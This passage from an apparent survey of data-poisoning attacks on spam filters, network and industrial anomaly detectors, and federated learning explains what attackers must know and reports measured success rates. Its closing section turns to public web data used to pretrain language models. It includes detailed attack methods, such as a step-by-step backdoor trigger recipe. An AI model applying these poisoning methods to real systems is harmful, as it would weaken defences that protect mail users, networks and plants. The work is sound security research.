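Here $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of words used. $S$ has the same form as $H$, with $1-f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. If most of the words have scores near 1, $H$ is close to 1 and $S$ is close to 0, so $I$ is close to 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure in between. Nelson and colleagues consider a legitimate message marked unsure nearly as bad for the user as one marked spam, since the user has to check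 unsure messages by hand.

### The attacker's knowledge as a vector

Nelson and colleagues represent what the attacker knows as a vector $\mathbf{p}$, whose entry $p_i$ is the probability that word $i$ appears in the next legitimate message. The attacker sends a message $\mathbf{a}$, the filter trains on it as spam, and a legitimate message $\mathbf{m}$ then arrives. Both messages are lists of which words are present. The attacker wants to make the expected spam score of the legitimate message as high as possible:

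$$\max_{\mathbf{a}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{m}\sim\mathbf{p}}\big[I_{\mathbf{a}}(\mathbf{m})\big]$$

Two properties of SpamBayes make this easy to solve. Including a word in the attack message does not change any other word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message containing it. Adding another word to $\mathbf{a}$ therefore never hurts the attacker.

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail treats every combination of words as equally likely, so the best attack is to include every possible word. In the dictionary attack, an attacker who knows only the victim's language approximates this with a dictionary. In the focused attack, the attacker knows exactly which message they want to block, so $p_i$ is 1 for the words in that message and 0 for all others. Including every possible word would still work, but the words of the target message are enough.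 Real attackers will usually know more than the first attacker and less than the second. Nelson and colleagues expected that the best attack of limited length could be derived from any given $\mathbf{p}$, but left this for future work.

Knowledge of the victim's mail helps the attacker because real word lists lack some of the words the victim's correspondents use, and long messages are conspicuous. If the attacker had a complete list and messages could be of any length, the best attack would be to send the whole list, whatever $\mathbf{p}$ was.

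### Dictionary attacks

Nelson and colleagues took samples of 10,000 messages from the TREC 2005 corpus, half of them spam, and compared three attacks. The first used the Aspell dictionary and the second the 90,000 most frequent words on Usenet. The third, which they call optimal, simulated an attacker who could include every possible token, meaning any word, misspelling, symbol or other unit that SpamBayes counts. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

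Barreno and colleagues later reported all three attacks at 1% of a smaller training set, of about 1,000 messages, as part of a test of a defence called RONI. Without the defence, the filter treated legitimate mail as follows:

| Words in the attack messages | Marked legitimate | Marked unsure | Marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
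| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The Usenet list and the dictionary share about 61,000 words, so the roughly 29,000 words found only in the Usenet list did more damage than the 37,500 or so found only in the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to slang and common misspellings, which appear in email but not in dictionaries. The Usenet attacker had no email to work from, and their word list came from postings written several years after the Enron mail, but the victim still lost about half of their legitimate mail.

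The gap between the last two rows is even larger. The tokens missing from both lists presumably include many surnames, product names and abbreviations used inside Enron, though the experiments do not break them down by type.

### Why rarer words are worth more

To see why these missing words matter, suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the attacker adds 101 messages that each contain every word on a list. The figures below leave out the smoothing step.

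| The word appears in | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 500 legitimate messages and 10 spam | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 20 legitimate messages and 1 spam | 0.05 | 0.83 |

Before the attack, the first word appears in 0.2% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. After the attack, it appears in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, or 2.2%, which gives a score of $2.2/(2.2+10) = 0.18$, so the filter still treats it as good evidence that a message is legitimate. The second word also appears in about 2% of spam after the attack, but in only 0.4% of legitimate mail, so it now counts as strong evidence of spam.

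101 such messages put every listed word into at least 2% of the spam, so any word in fewer than about 2% of legitimate messages scores above 0.5. Raising the common word's score to 0.5 would take about 545 messages, and raising it to 0.83 would take nearly 5,000. A word that appears in no legitimate training message, such as the name of a new supplier, gets a score of 1.

The attacker is also much less likely to know the rarer word, which appears in only one legitimate message in 250. If they obtained 100 independent messages from the victim's own source, they would almost certainly see the common word but would have a 67% chance of missing the rarer one. Mail from a different company might never contain it. A single word this rare is also not enough for an indiscriminate attack. To block most of the victim's mail, the attacker needs so many of these words that nearly every message contains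 several.

### The size of the attack messages

These attacks are larger than "1% of the messages" suggests. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset, and the Aspell attack contained 7 times as many. This implies that an ordinary message had roughly 290 tokens, while each Usenet attack message had 90,000. Excluding messages of more than a few thousand words from training would stop the attack in this form.

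If the attacker has to keep messages short, knowing the victim's vocabulary can decide whether the attack works. Suppose each message is limited to 300 words. An attacker who spread the 90,000-word list evenly would put each word in only one message in 300, so the rarer word in the example could never score above about 0.45, however many messages they sent. An attacker who knew which 3,000 words mattered could use each of them 100 times in 1,000 messages, which would raise the rarer word's score to 0.81. That is still a large attack, equal to a tenth of the original training set, but no single message would stand out by its length.

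Spammers do not seem to have taken up the idea at the time. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wrote that the new attack was very similar to the 2004 one, which he had co-authored, and that he had not seen spammers using it.

### Focused attacks

In the focused attack, the attacker wants to block one particular message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its staff. The bid may also follow a common template, which makes more of its words easy to guess.

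To test this, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages at random as targets. They simulated partial knowledge by letting the attacker guess each word of a target with a fixed probability, then added 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

Barreno and colleagues repeated the experiment with attack messages making up 1% of a training set of about 1,000:

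| Share of the target's words guessed | Marked legitimate | Marked unsure | Marked spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

The percentages vary considerably between versions of the experiment. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the 2008 paper reports that the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Barreno's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2008), reports nearly 100%. In every version, the attack works better the more words the attacker guesses, and it can succeed even if the attacker doesn't know most of them. The attack messages sharply raise the scores of the guessed words. They also add to the total amount of spam, which lowers the scores of the other words, but only slightly.

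However, the simulated attacker is as likely to guess an unusual surname as the word "please". A real attacker would guess common words much more easily, and the worked example suggests that these words help the attacker less. Guessing the most common 30% of a message's words would therefore probably do less damage than the table suggests. The contractor has an advantage because they know the unusual words from their own trade. Anyone who has taken part in an email thread also has an advantage, since the next reply is likely to repeat its names and subject. An attacker who already knows something about the victim can learn these words without a corpus.

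### Guessing good words to evade a filter

Spammers had been adding legitimate-looking words to their messages for years, mostly to evade filters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words it takes to get a spam message past a filter. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The naive Bayes filter, like SpamBayes, treats each word as independent evidence, while the maximum entropy filter adjusts all its word weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. Both add up the weights of the words in a message and compare the total with a threshold.

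Lowd and Meek assumed that the average attacker would find legitimate mail hard to obtain. Their passive attacker therefore never sees any, and also gets no response from the filter. This attacker picks words from public sources: newswire articles from 1987, written and spoken British English, and Usenet postings from 1992. The active attacker can send test messages and see whether the filter blocks them. They start with one blocked message and one accepted message, and change one word at a time until they have a blocked message and an accepted message that differ by a single word. They then add each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked message. If the filter accepts the result, the word is a good one.

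| How the attacker chose the words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes things worse | Makes things worse |
| Most frequent on Usenet | 898 | 845 |
| Frequent in newswire but rare in spam | 112 | 735 |
| Frequent on Usenet but rare in spam | 257 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
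| Best words found by testing | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

The figures are the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter. Adding random dictionary words backfired. By 2004 most email was spam, and much of it already contained random words, so an unusual dictionary word was more likely to have appeared in spam than in legitimate mail. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better, and an attacker can easily collect spam to find out which words are rare in it.

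A poisoner can use a dictionary that would harm an evader, because every badly chosen word makes an evader's message look more like spam, while a word that the victim's correspondents never use only takes up space in a poisoner's message. An evader can also stop after finding enough good words, but an indiscriminate poisoner has to cover most of what legitimate senders might write. In *Adversarial Learning*, a related study of attacks by query, Lowd and Meek found that an evader who tried only 1,000 words did almost as well as one who tried 23,000.

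Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was frequent retraining. Adding the words found by testing cut the spam that the filters blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%, but retraining on recent mail that included the padded spam reversed almost all of the loss. However, a poisoner also needs the filter to be retrained on padded spam. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) cites a warning by the filtering company Postini that users who correct a filter's mistakes may teach it to associate good words with spam.

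In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) demonstrated this on POPFile, a filter that, unlike SpamBayes, counted every repetition of a word within a message. They took a short legitimate email that thanked the recipient, promised to look at something next week and wished them a nice weekend. They then sent three spam messages, each with the words "thanks", "next" and "end" added 1,000 times. POPFile let all three through. After the user marked them as spam, POPFile classified the legitimate email as spam too. They had chosen the words to fit that email, but all three are among the 1,000 most common in English. The attack exploited how POPFile counted words, so they suggested capping the number of repetitions it counts.

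### How stable is legitimate vocabulary?

A word list made from other people's writing, or from old mail, is useful only if legitimate vocabulary is similar across people and over time. Guillion and Graham-Cumming looked up 100 of the most common English words in the word counts of several long-time POPFile users. Depending on the user, between 50% and 80% of the words were more typical of legitimate mail than of spam, and many had scores close to 0.5. So a spammer who picks one of these words at random can't be sure whether it will make a message look more like legitimate mail or more like spam to a given person's filter. This matters more to an evader than to a poisoner, who only needs to know that the victim's correspondents use the word.

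The evidence on change over time is indirect. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, the best passive list against naive Bayes came from newswire articles 17 years older than the mail, and the best one against the maximum entropy filter came from Usenet postings 12 years older. This suggests that general English vocabulary changes slowly enough for an attacker to use old text. The lists contained only lower-case dictionary words and no proper names, so the results do not show the same for the vocabulary of a particular office.

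People who maintain filters are more wary of old mail. The SpamAssassin project's corpus policy (2004) asks contributors to avoid legitimate mail more than 18 months old and, ideally, any more than 12 months old, because legitimate email changes over time. The limit for spam is six months. These are rules of thumb for setting a filter's scores, which takes more care than filling a poisoned message with plausible words.

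An attacker can therefore probably use the same list of ordinary words for years and against many victims. But names of colleagues, customers and projects vary from one organisation to the next, and some go out of use when a project ends or an employee leaves, so public corpora lack most of the words that would be most useful to a poisoner. An attacker with the whole Enron corpus would know a great deal about how managers write to each other, but the names in it would be of little use against another company today.

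### Filters that use more than words

SpamBayes relied on word counts alone, which made it convenient to study, but some filters of the time also used other evidence. SpamAssassin combined a similar learner with many other tests, so Barreno expected that the attacks might have little overall effect on it. Large mail providers now also check whether a message really comes from the domain it claims, consider the sender's reputation, and analyse the text with neural networks. Even perfect knowledge of the victim's vocabulary gives an attacker no influence over the reputation of the victim's correspondents. It is also much harder for an attacker to supply 1% of the training messages for a model trained on the mail of many millions of users than for one trained on the mail of a single office.

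Neural networks also undermine the reasoning behind the dictionary attack, which assumes that one word's score doesn't affect another's. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, and training on one message can change how the network treats many others, so adding words to an attack message could weaken it. The attacker would need to predict how the network will respond to whole messages, and $\mathbf{p}$ is not enough for that. The percentages measured on SpamBayes therefore can't be applied to these filters.

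Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could disguise a list of good words by using a language model to turn them into sentences. Any current chatbot can do this, and can also write convincing office email in many styles, so the attacker doesn't need to collect any. But a general-purpose model has no access to the names of a private company's customers unless they have appeared in public or the attacker supplies them.

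## Network traffic and industrial systems: what an attacker can observe

Someone attacking a network can sometimes eavesdrop on its traffic, whereas a spammer has to guess what a stranger's mail looks like. Kloft and Laskov assume that such an eavesdropper collects approximately the data the detector learns from. Whether a real attacker can do this depends mostly on where they can eavesdrop and what the detector measures.

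### Where the attacker has to listen

A detector in front of a web server learns from all visitors' requests. To record the same requests, an attacker needs access to a part of the network that they all cross, such as the server's local network or the last router before it. An attacker who has broken into one visitor's computer sees only that visitor's requests. From these the attacker can learn what a normal request looks like, as they could by using the website, but not how often other people make each kind of request.

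Encryption makes eavesdropping less useful to an attacker. Kloft and Laskov (2010) tested their analysis on recorded web requests, which most sites then received unencrypted. Browsers now encrypt most requests, so a detector that reads them has to run on the server or on a machine that decrypts the traffic. An attacker who intercepts the traffic before it is decrypted gets only ciphertext.

Many detectors never use the contents of network traffic. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that use the connection logs of Zeek, a popular network monitoring program. Each entry gives the addresses and ports at both ends, the protocol, the start time and duration, the number of packets and bytes in each direction, and whether the connection opened and closed normally. Ordinary web encryption leaves nearly all of this visible.

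| What the detector measures | Where an eavesdropper has to listen | What encryption hides |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of web requests | Where all visitors' requests pass | The contents, unless the attacker listens after decryption |
| Connection records | At the edge of the monitored network | Little, unless a VPN bundles many connections into one |
| Traffic volumes on a backbone | On every link, inside the operator's network | Nothing |
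| Sensor readings in a plant | Between the sensors and their controller, or in the plant's archive | The readings, if the plant encrypts them |

### Imitating overheard traffic

An attacker who can read the contents of network traffic may not need to watch it for long. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla et al., 2006) considers an attacker who wants to send a malicious packet past PAYL. This detector, which Kloft and Laskov count as a centroid detector, records how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal packets. The attacker watches normal traffic to the target and estimates these frequencies. They then encode the malicious code by swapping byte values, so that its most common bytes become the most common bytes in normal traffic, and add padding to correct the remaining differences. A short decoder in the packet restores the code when it arrives.

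This is evasion, but a poisoner who wants the detector to accept their packets as training data needs the same profile. A rough calculation shows how much traffic it takes to estimate one. If an attacker observes $N$ independent bytes, the share of the total frequency that they assign to the wrong byte values is, on average, at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{256}{N}}$$

A full-sized packet carries about 1,460 bytes, so 100 packets would give an error of at most 2%. A busy server receives that many in seconds. Real bytes are not independent, and PAYL keeps separate profiles for packets of different lengths, so an attacker would need more than 100 packets, but probably not many more.

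A more detailed profile is harder to copy. If the detector counts pairs of adjacent bytes, there are 65,536 possible values instead of 256, so by the same formula the attacker needs 256 times as much traffic for the same guarantee, or about 25,600 packets. The attacker also has to match many more frequencies while keeping the malicious code intact.

### How quickly the attacker's data goes out of date

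Normal traffic changes even within one network. Severi and colleagues used recordings of a university network from three periods, training on two and testing on the third. They compared the harmless traffic in the training and test data using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The distance averaged 0.24 across the fields of the connection log. An attacker with an old recording of the target network therefore has only an approximation of its current traffic.

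The normal data from an industrial plant also changes over time. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites tests on two datasets recorded at different times from the same water-treatment testbed. The data had drifted enough to make a detector trained on the older set useless. Data from a different plant would usually be an even worse guide to the target's normal behavior. Two public datasets from water systems have 51 and 126 measurements, and an attacker could learn little about one plant's tank levels from a recording of the other's.

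Drift is less of a problem for an eavesdropper who keeps listening. Suppose they can see every point that enters a centroid detector's training data. If the detector remembers the last 1,000 points and always discards the oldest, the eavesdropper knows its centre exactly after 1,000 points, even if they knew nothing before. Another of the updating rules that Kloft and Laskov describe is

$$\mathbf{c}' = \mathbf{c} + \frac{1}{n}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c})$$

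If an eavesdropper starts with a wrong guess and applies the same updates, each point multiplies their error by $1 - 1/n$. With $n = 1{,}000$, 37% of the original error remains after 1,000 points and less than 1% after 5,000. If the detector instead weights all past points equally, an eavesdropper who arrives after the first 10,000 points has to observe another 990,000 to reduce their error to 1% of its initial value.

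Under these conditions, Kloft and Laskov's assumption of precise knowledge is reasonable. It requires the attacker to see all the training data in the form the detector receives it, and to know which points the detector accepted.

### Poisoning the monitor of a backbone network

The operator of a backbone network can easily count the bytes that cross each link, but it is harder to track each flow, meaning all the traffic that enters the network at one place and leaves at another. Some detectors therefore look for unusual flows using only the link counts. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a detector of this kind using data from Abilene, a network that connected American universities.

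Abilene had 12 access points and 15 two-way links between them. Counting each direction separately gives 30 links, and the connections into and out of the access points add 24, for a total of 54 measurements. Rubinstein and colleagues averaged each measurement over five-minute intervals, which produced 2,016 rows of data per week.

Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, for instance with the time of day, so a few patterns account for most of the variation in the 54 numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns. It takes the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The detector keeps the first four directions, which form the columns of a matrix $\mathbf{P}$, and treats any combination of them as normal. For a new measurement $\mathbf{y}$, with $\bar{\mathbf{y}}$ the average of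 the training data, it computes the part that these directions do not explain:

$$\mathbf{r} = (\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^{\top})(\mathbf{y}-\bar{\mathbf{y}})$$

If this residual is too large, the detector raises an alarm.

The attacker plans to flood one flow with traffic in a denial-of-service attack. Normally the flood would leave a large residual, because it raises the volume only on that flow's links. The attacker controls the access point where the flow begins, and spends the week before the attack adding varying amounts of junk traffic, or "chaff", to the same flow. PCA picks the directions of greatest variation, so when the detector retrains, its four directions tilt towards this flow. The flood then looks more like normal variation and leaves a smaller residual.

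Rubinstein and colleagues compared two ways of choosing how much chaff to add. An uninformed attacker tosses a coin in each interval and adds either nothing or a fixed amount. A locally informed attacker sees how much traffic is entering at the compromised access point. They add chaff when that traffic is above average, and add more the further above average it is.

The local information helps because it lets the attacker create more variation with the same amount of chaff. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 units for the traffic on a link and 10 for the chaff. If the chaff is independent of the traffic, the variance of their sum is $20^2 + 10^2 = 500$. If the two rise and fall exactly together, it is $(20 + 10)^2 = 900$.

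In the tests on Abilene data, the locally informed attacker increased the rate of missed attacks more than the uninformed one. The detector missed 4% of attacks when it trained on clean data. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the poisoned links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. An attacker who increased the chaff gradually over three weeks, raising traffic by 5% from week to week, had a 50% chance of evading detection. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, by the same researchers, concludes that such slow attacks need much less chaff and take only moderately longer.

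The uninformed attacker is useful for comparison but not very realistic, because anyone who has enough control of an access point to add traffic to a flow can presumably also count the bytes passing through that point.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) also tests a globally informed attacker, who sees the traffic on the whole network. This attacker can use any strategy available to the other two, so the best global attack must be at least as strong as theirs. Few people other than the operator could watch every link of a national backbone, so the global attacker is best understood as a worst case and the locally informed attacker as a plausible intruder.

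### A more robust detector

Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more than four directions did not protect the detector. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) instead replaces ordinary PCA with PCA-Grid, which looks for directions with a large typical spread, using a measure that a minority of extreme values can barely change. It also uses a new alarm threshold, because the usual one would have flagged too much normal traffic when combined with PCA-Grid.

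Antidote performed about as well as ordinary PCA on clean data. When the locally informed attacker added 10% chaff, PCA's ability to separate attacks from normal traffic fell sharply, while Antidote's fell only slightly.

Each detector's vulnerability also depended on which flow the attacker chose. Ordinary PCA was consistently weak on the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, where changes in volume left only small residuals even without poisoning. PCA-Grid had larger residuals on nearly all flows, though both detectors remained moderately weak on one flow at Washington. An attacker could look for a weak flow before choosing which access point to break into, but this requires global knowledge of the detector's normal directions, which local traffic counts do not provide.

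There are two reasons for caution about the size of the improvement. First, ordinary PCA was a fragile baseline. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, had found it difficult to tune on a week of traffic from Abilene and from Geant, a European backbone. Second, the chaff was designed to increase variance, which PCA-Grid largely ignores, so an attacker who knew about PCA-Grid might choose different chaff.

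### An attacker with a dataset of their own

The attacker in Severi and colleagues' study plans a backdoor attack using a separate set of labelled traffic from a similar source, without seeing any of the victim's training data. The victim is a two-class classifier that separates botnet traffic (from computers under a criminal's remote control) from harmless traffic. The attack trains it to accept malicious traffic that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The attacker can't change any labels and can only make machines inside the network open extra connections, which become part of traffic that the defender labels harmless.

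They build the trigger as follows:

1. They train a decision tree on their own data and pick the eight features that best separate the two classes.
2. They choose high values for these features, usually the 95th percentile among malicious examples, because an attacker can add connections but cannot remove them.
3. They find the real malicious example that comes closest to these values.
4. They extract an unbroken run of connections from that example that produces the values.
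5. They replay those connections from machines whose traffic the defender will label harmless.

After the classifier retrains, the attacker adds the same connections to real botnet traffic. A classifier made of many decision trees mistook up to 70% of the test examples with the trigger for harmless traffic when 0.1% of the training examples were poisoned, and 95% when 1% were poisoned. The attack hardly changed the classifier's performance on other traffic.

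Severi and colleagues also tried choosing the features by querying the victim's classifier. On average, this worked no better than using the attacker's own data, so a defender would have gained little by blocking outsiders' queries. How the classifier represented its data mattered much more. When a neural network first compressed blocks of 100 connections into its own features, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time at 1% poisoning and 63% at 10% poisoning.

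The attacker can also use their data to make the trigger less conspicuous. The important features restrict only some fields of the added connections, such as the protocol and port. The attacker fills the other fields with values that occur together in their own harmless traffic. They look up which services use that port and how those connections usually end, then choose packet and byte counts that fit. An anomaly detector trained on a clean tenth of the training set was almost useless at finding the poisoned examples, whether or not the attacker took this extra step.

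These results are good evidence that an attacker doesn't need the training sample, but they are less informative about how similar the attacker's own data has to be. In the main experiment, the attacker's dataset was a random 15% of the last recording from the victim's own network, and the other 85% was the test set. The network had about nine million recorded connections over the three periods, so if the recordings were similar in size, the attacker had around 450,000 of them. To collect that many, an attacker would need to have already been inside the network or had access to its logs.

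### Sensors that lie to the detector

In an industrial plant, controllers read sensors and operate pumps and valves. An attacker who makes a sensor report a falsely low water level can cause the controller to overfill a tank. Plants use anomaly detectors to catch readings that do not fit the physical process.

Kravchik and colleagues consider an attacker who controls one or more sensors and knows their past readings. Such an attacker could plausibly have this data, since the compromised sensors produce it. They also assume that the attacker knows the detector completely, on the grounds that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar readings accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error stays above a threshold for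 long enough. The plant retrains it only on data that raised no alarm.

One of their attacks uses the same idea as the attack on the centroid detector. The attacker starts with normal readings and moves halfway towards the readings they eventually want to send. If a copy of the detector raises an alarm, they take a smaller step. Otherwise they add the new readings to the poison, retrain the copy, and continue from there. Their other attack works backwards through the training process to calculate how changing the poison would affect the trained network.

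Kravchik and colleagues tested these attacks on data from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore that researchers built for security experiments. They tried to hide seven attacks on water-level sensors from detectors that used between 2 and 30 consecutive readings. The step-by-step method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and detector, and the other method succeeded in 20. Detectors that used more readings generally took more poisoned data to fool.

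Two years earlier, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same kind of detector. They could hide only four of ten SWaT attacks, and only after making those attacks milder. Monitoring two more related sensors stopped three of the four, and lowering the alarm threshold stopped the last. Both studies gave the attacker full knowledge, so much of the difference probably comes from the choice of attacks. Many of the 2020 attacks pushed a sensor far outside its normal range, for instance to 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1. None of the 2022 attacks shifted a reading by more than the width of the normal range.

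### Removing knowledge of the detector

Kravchik and colleagues then used artificial signals to test attackers who knew less. When the attacker guessed the wrong optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights during training), the poison often still worked. In the paper's text, they report that 13 of 32 successful attacks carried over to one alternative optimizer and 9 of 32 to another. But their detailed results list only 16 successful attacks, so the true rates appear to be about 81% and 56%.

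The attacker could also misjudge how many readings the detector looked at together. Poison made for a shorter sequence than the detector used worked in 9 out of 10 cases with the step-by-step method, while poison made for a longer one usually failed, so an attacker who is unsure does better to guess low. However, these tests added all the poison to the training data at once, and a detector in use would have a chance to reject each piece.

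The attack failed in all 70 configurations when the attacker assumed an autoencoder but the defender used a convolutional network. The poison reduced the convolutional network's error on the planned attack by a similar amount, but not enough to prevent an alarm.

In all these tests, the attacker had the right data and lacked only details of the detector. The tests therefore do not show how well an attacker would have done with another plant's data or an old recording.

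### Knowing how a plant reacts

Recorded data has another limitation in a plant, because the plant reacts to poisoned readings. If a sensor reports a false flow rate, the controller adjusts a valve, which changes other readings that the detector also receives. An attacker who has only watched normal operation may not know how those readings will change.

Kravchik and colleagues used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 controls. The attacker falsifies one sensor's readings to make the plant shut down. Copying how the plant had responded to the planned attack did not work, because the detector raised alarms about the other readings. The researchers had to train two models on data from many simulated attacks, one to predict how the plant would respond to each poisoned sample and another to predict whether the sample would cause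 an early shutdown.

With these models, all four planned attacks succeeded after between 4 and 11 pieces of poisoned data. In three cases the detector then raised no alarms. In the fourth it raised alarms only just before the shutdown, after the attacker had stopped falsifying the readings.

A real attacker would have to either simulate the target plant accurately or experiment on the plant itself and risk discovery. Kravchik and colleagues rejected experiments on a real testbed as too expensive and potentially unsafe. Eavesdropping would help an attacker build a simulation but would not be enough alone, because normal data contains few examples of how the plant behaves when someone interferes with it.

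### Random and similar contamination

An attacker who knows the average of the normal data could use it to choose poison that looks ordinary. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this on SWaT. They trained 11 detectors on clean data mixed with recorded attacks that were treated as normal. They picked the attack recordings either at random or by how close they were to the average of the clean training data. The added attacks amounted to between 1% and 10% of the clean data.

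The table shows the performance of seven of the detectors, measured by F1 score. This score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density compared with its neighbours' | 0.88 | 0.66 |
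| Angle-based | Angles to nearby points | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest point | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| PCA | Part that the main directions do not explain | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate it | 0.73 | 0.00 |

The random attacker, who needs no knowledge of normal data, usually did more harm than the attacker who used the average. Adding 1% random attack data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.85 to about 0.34. The attack data closest to the average often did less damage at low levels, but the damage became severe for some detectors at 10%.

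Knowing the normal data may still be useful to an attacker. Ozbek and colleagues call their selection rule one simple heuristic and say their results do not show that random selection is stronger than a properly optimised attack. A detector may also learn little about more extreme attacks from recordings that are close to the average, whereas a random selection covers all kinds. A nearest-neighbour detector that has learned a few examples of each attack will accept others like them.

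The design of the experiment also affects the comparison. At 1%, the attacker adds about 2,800 of the roughly 38,000 available attack recordings, or 7%. At 10%, the attacker adds 72% of them, so the random and similar selections must overlap heavily, which may be why the similar data does so much more damage at that level. For most of the detectors, the researchers divided the data at random, so the poison and the test attacks can come from moments close together in the same incident. An attacker planning a new attack would not have recordings of it. The researchers also chose the settings of the two neural detectors partly for their performance against the similar data at 10%, which gave those detectors an advantage against that attack.

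PCA did well in Ozbek and colleagues' tests, although chaff had seriously weakened it on Abilene. The attacks help explain the difference, since Rubinstein and colleagues designed their chaff to exploit PCA, while Ozbek and colleagues used the same poison against every detector.

### Participants in shared training

Some organisations use federated learning to train a detector together without pooling their data. Each participant trains on its own data and sends the result to a server, which combines the results and sends the shared model back. A malicious participant can therefore poison the model. It also receives information about the other participants' normal data through the shared model, without eavesdropping.

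A shared centroid detector shows how much this can reveal. Suppose $k$ participants have equal amounts of data and the common centre $\mathbf{c}$ is the average of their individual centres. A participant whose own centre is $\mathbf{c}_1$ can calculate the average of all the others:

$$\mathbf{c}_{\text{others}} = \frac{k\,\mathbf{c}-\mathbf{c}_1}{k-1}$$

With two participants, each learns the other's centre exactly. With a hundred, the attacker learns the average of the other 99 centres but not what is normal at any one participant. That average is enough to attack the common model. Encrypting the individual contributions would not prevent this, because the attacker needs only the combined model, which participants must receive to use it.

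F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes attacks on a shared detector that judges how unusual it is for one program to launch another. In one such attack, a malicious participant reports many rare launches unrelated to the planned attack. These fill the bottom of the score distribution and lower the thresholds for every category of anomaly, so the launch the attacker cares about may look less unusual. To do this well, the attacker must know which launches are rare across all participants, and the shared model can help them find out.

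An outsider on the network may also be able to learn which participants contribute most to the model's accuracy on one class of data. Severi (2024), in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, studied an attacker who can interrupt connections between participants and the server, and who tries to identify these participants and then block them. In tests on image classifiers, combining this blocking with poisoned contributions seriously reduced accuracy on the chosen class, even when the participants encrypted their communications.

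## Web text: when the training data and its filters are public

An outsider can download the text used to train many language models, but usually has to break in to get a company's network logs or a plant's sensor readings. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, teaches it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web.

### A training sample anyone can download

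Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, crawl the web themselves. Many other developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) built from 96 of these snapshots and published with the code that produced it. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and a much smaller filtered version, DCLM-Baseline, both of which were released.

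For some models, all the pretraining data is public. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a model was trained on a given text, lists OLMo 2's sources as DCLM-Baseline and public collections of academic papers, mathematics, encyclopedia articles and code. An outsider can therefore obtain the training data $\mathcal{D}$ itself and does not need the estimate $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$.

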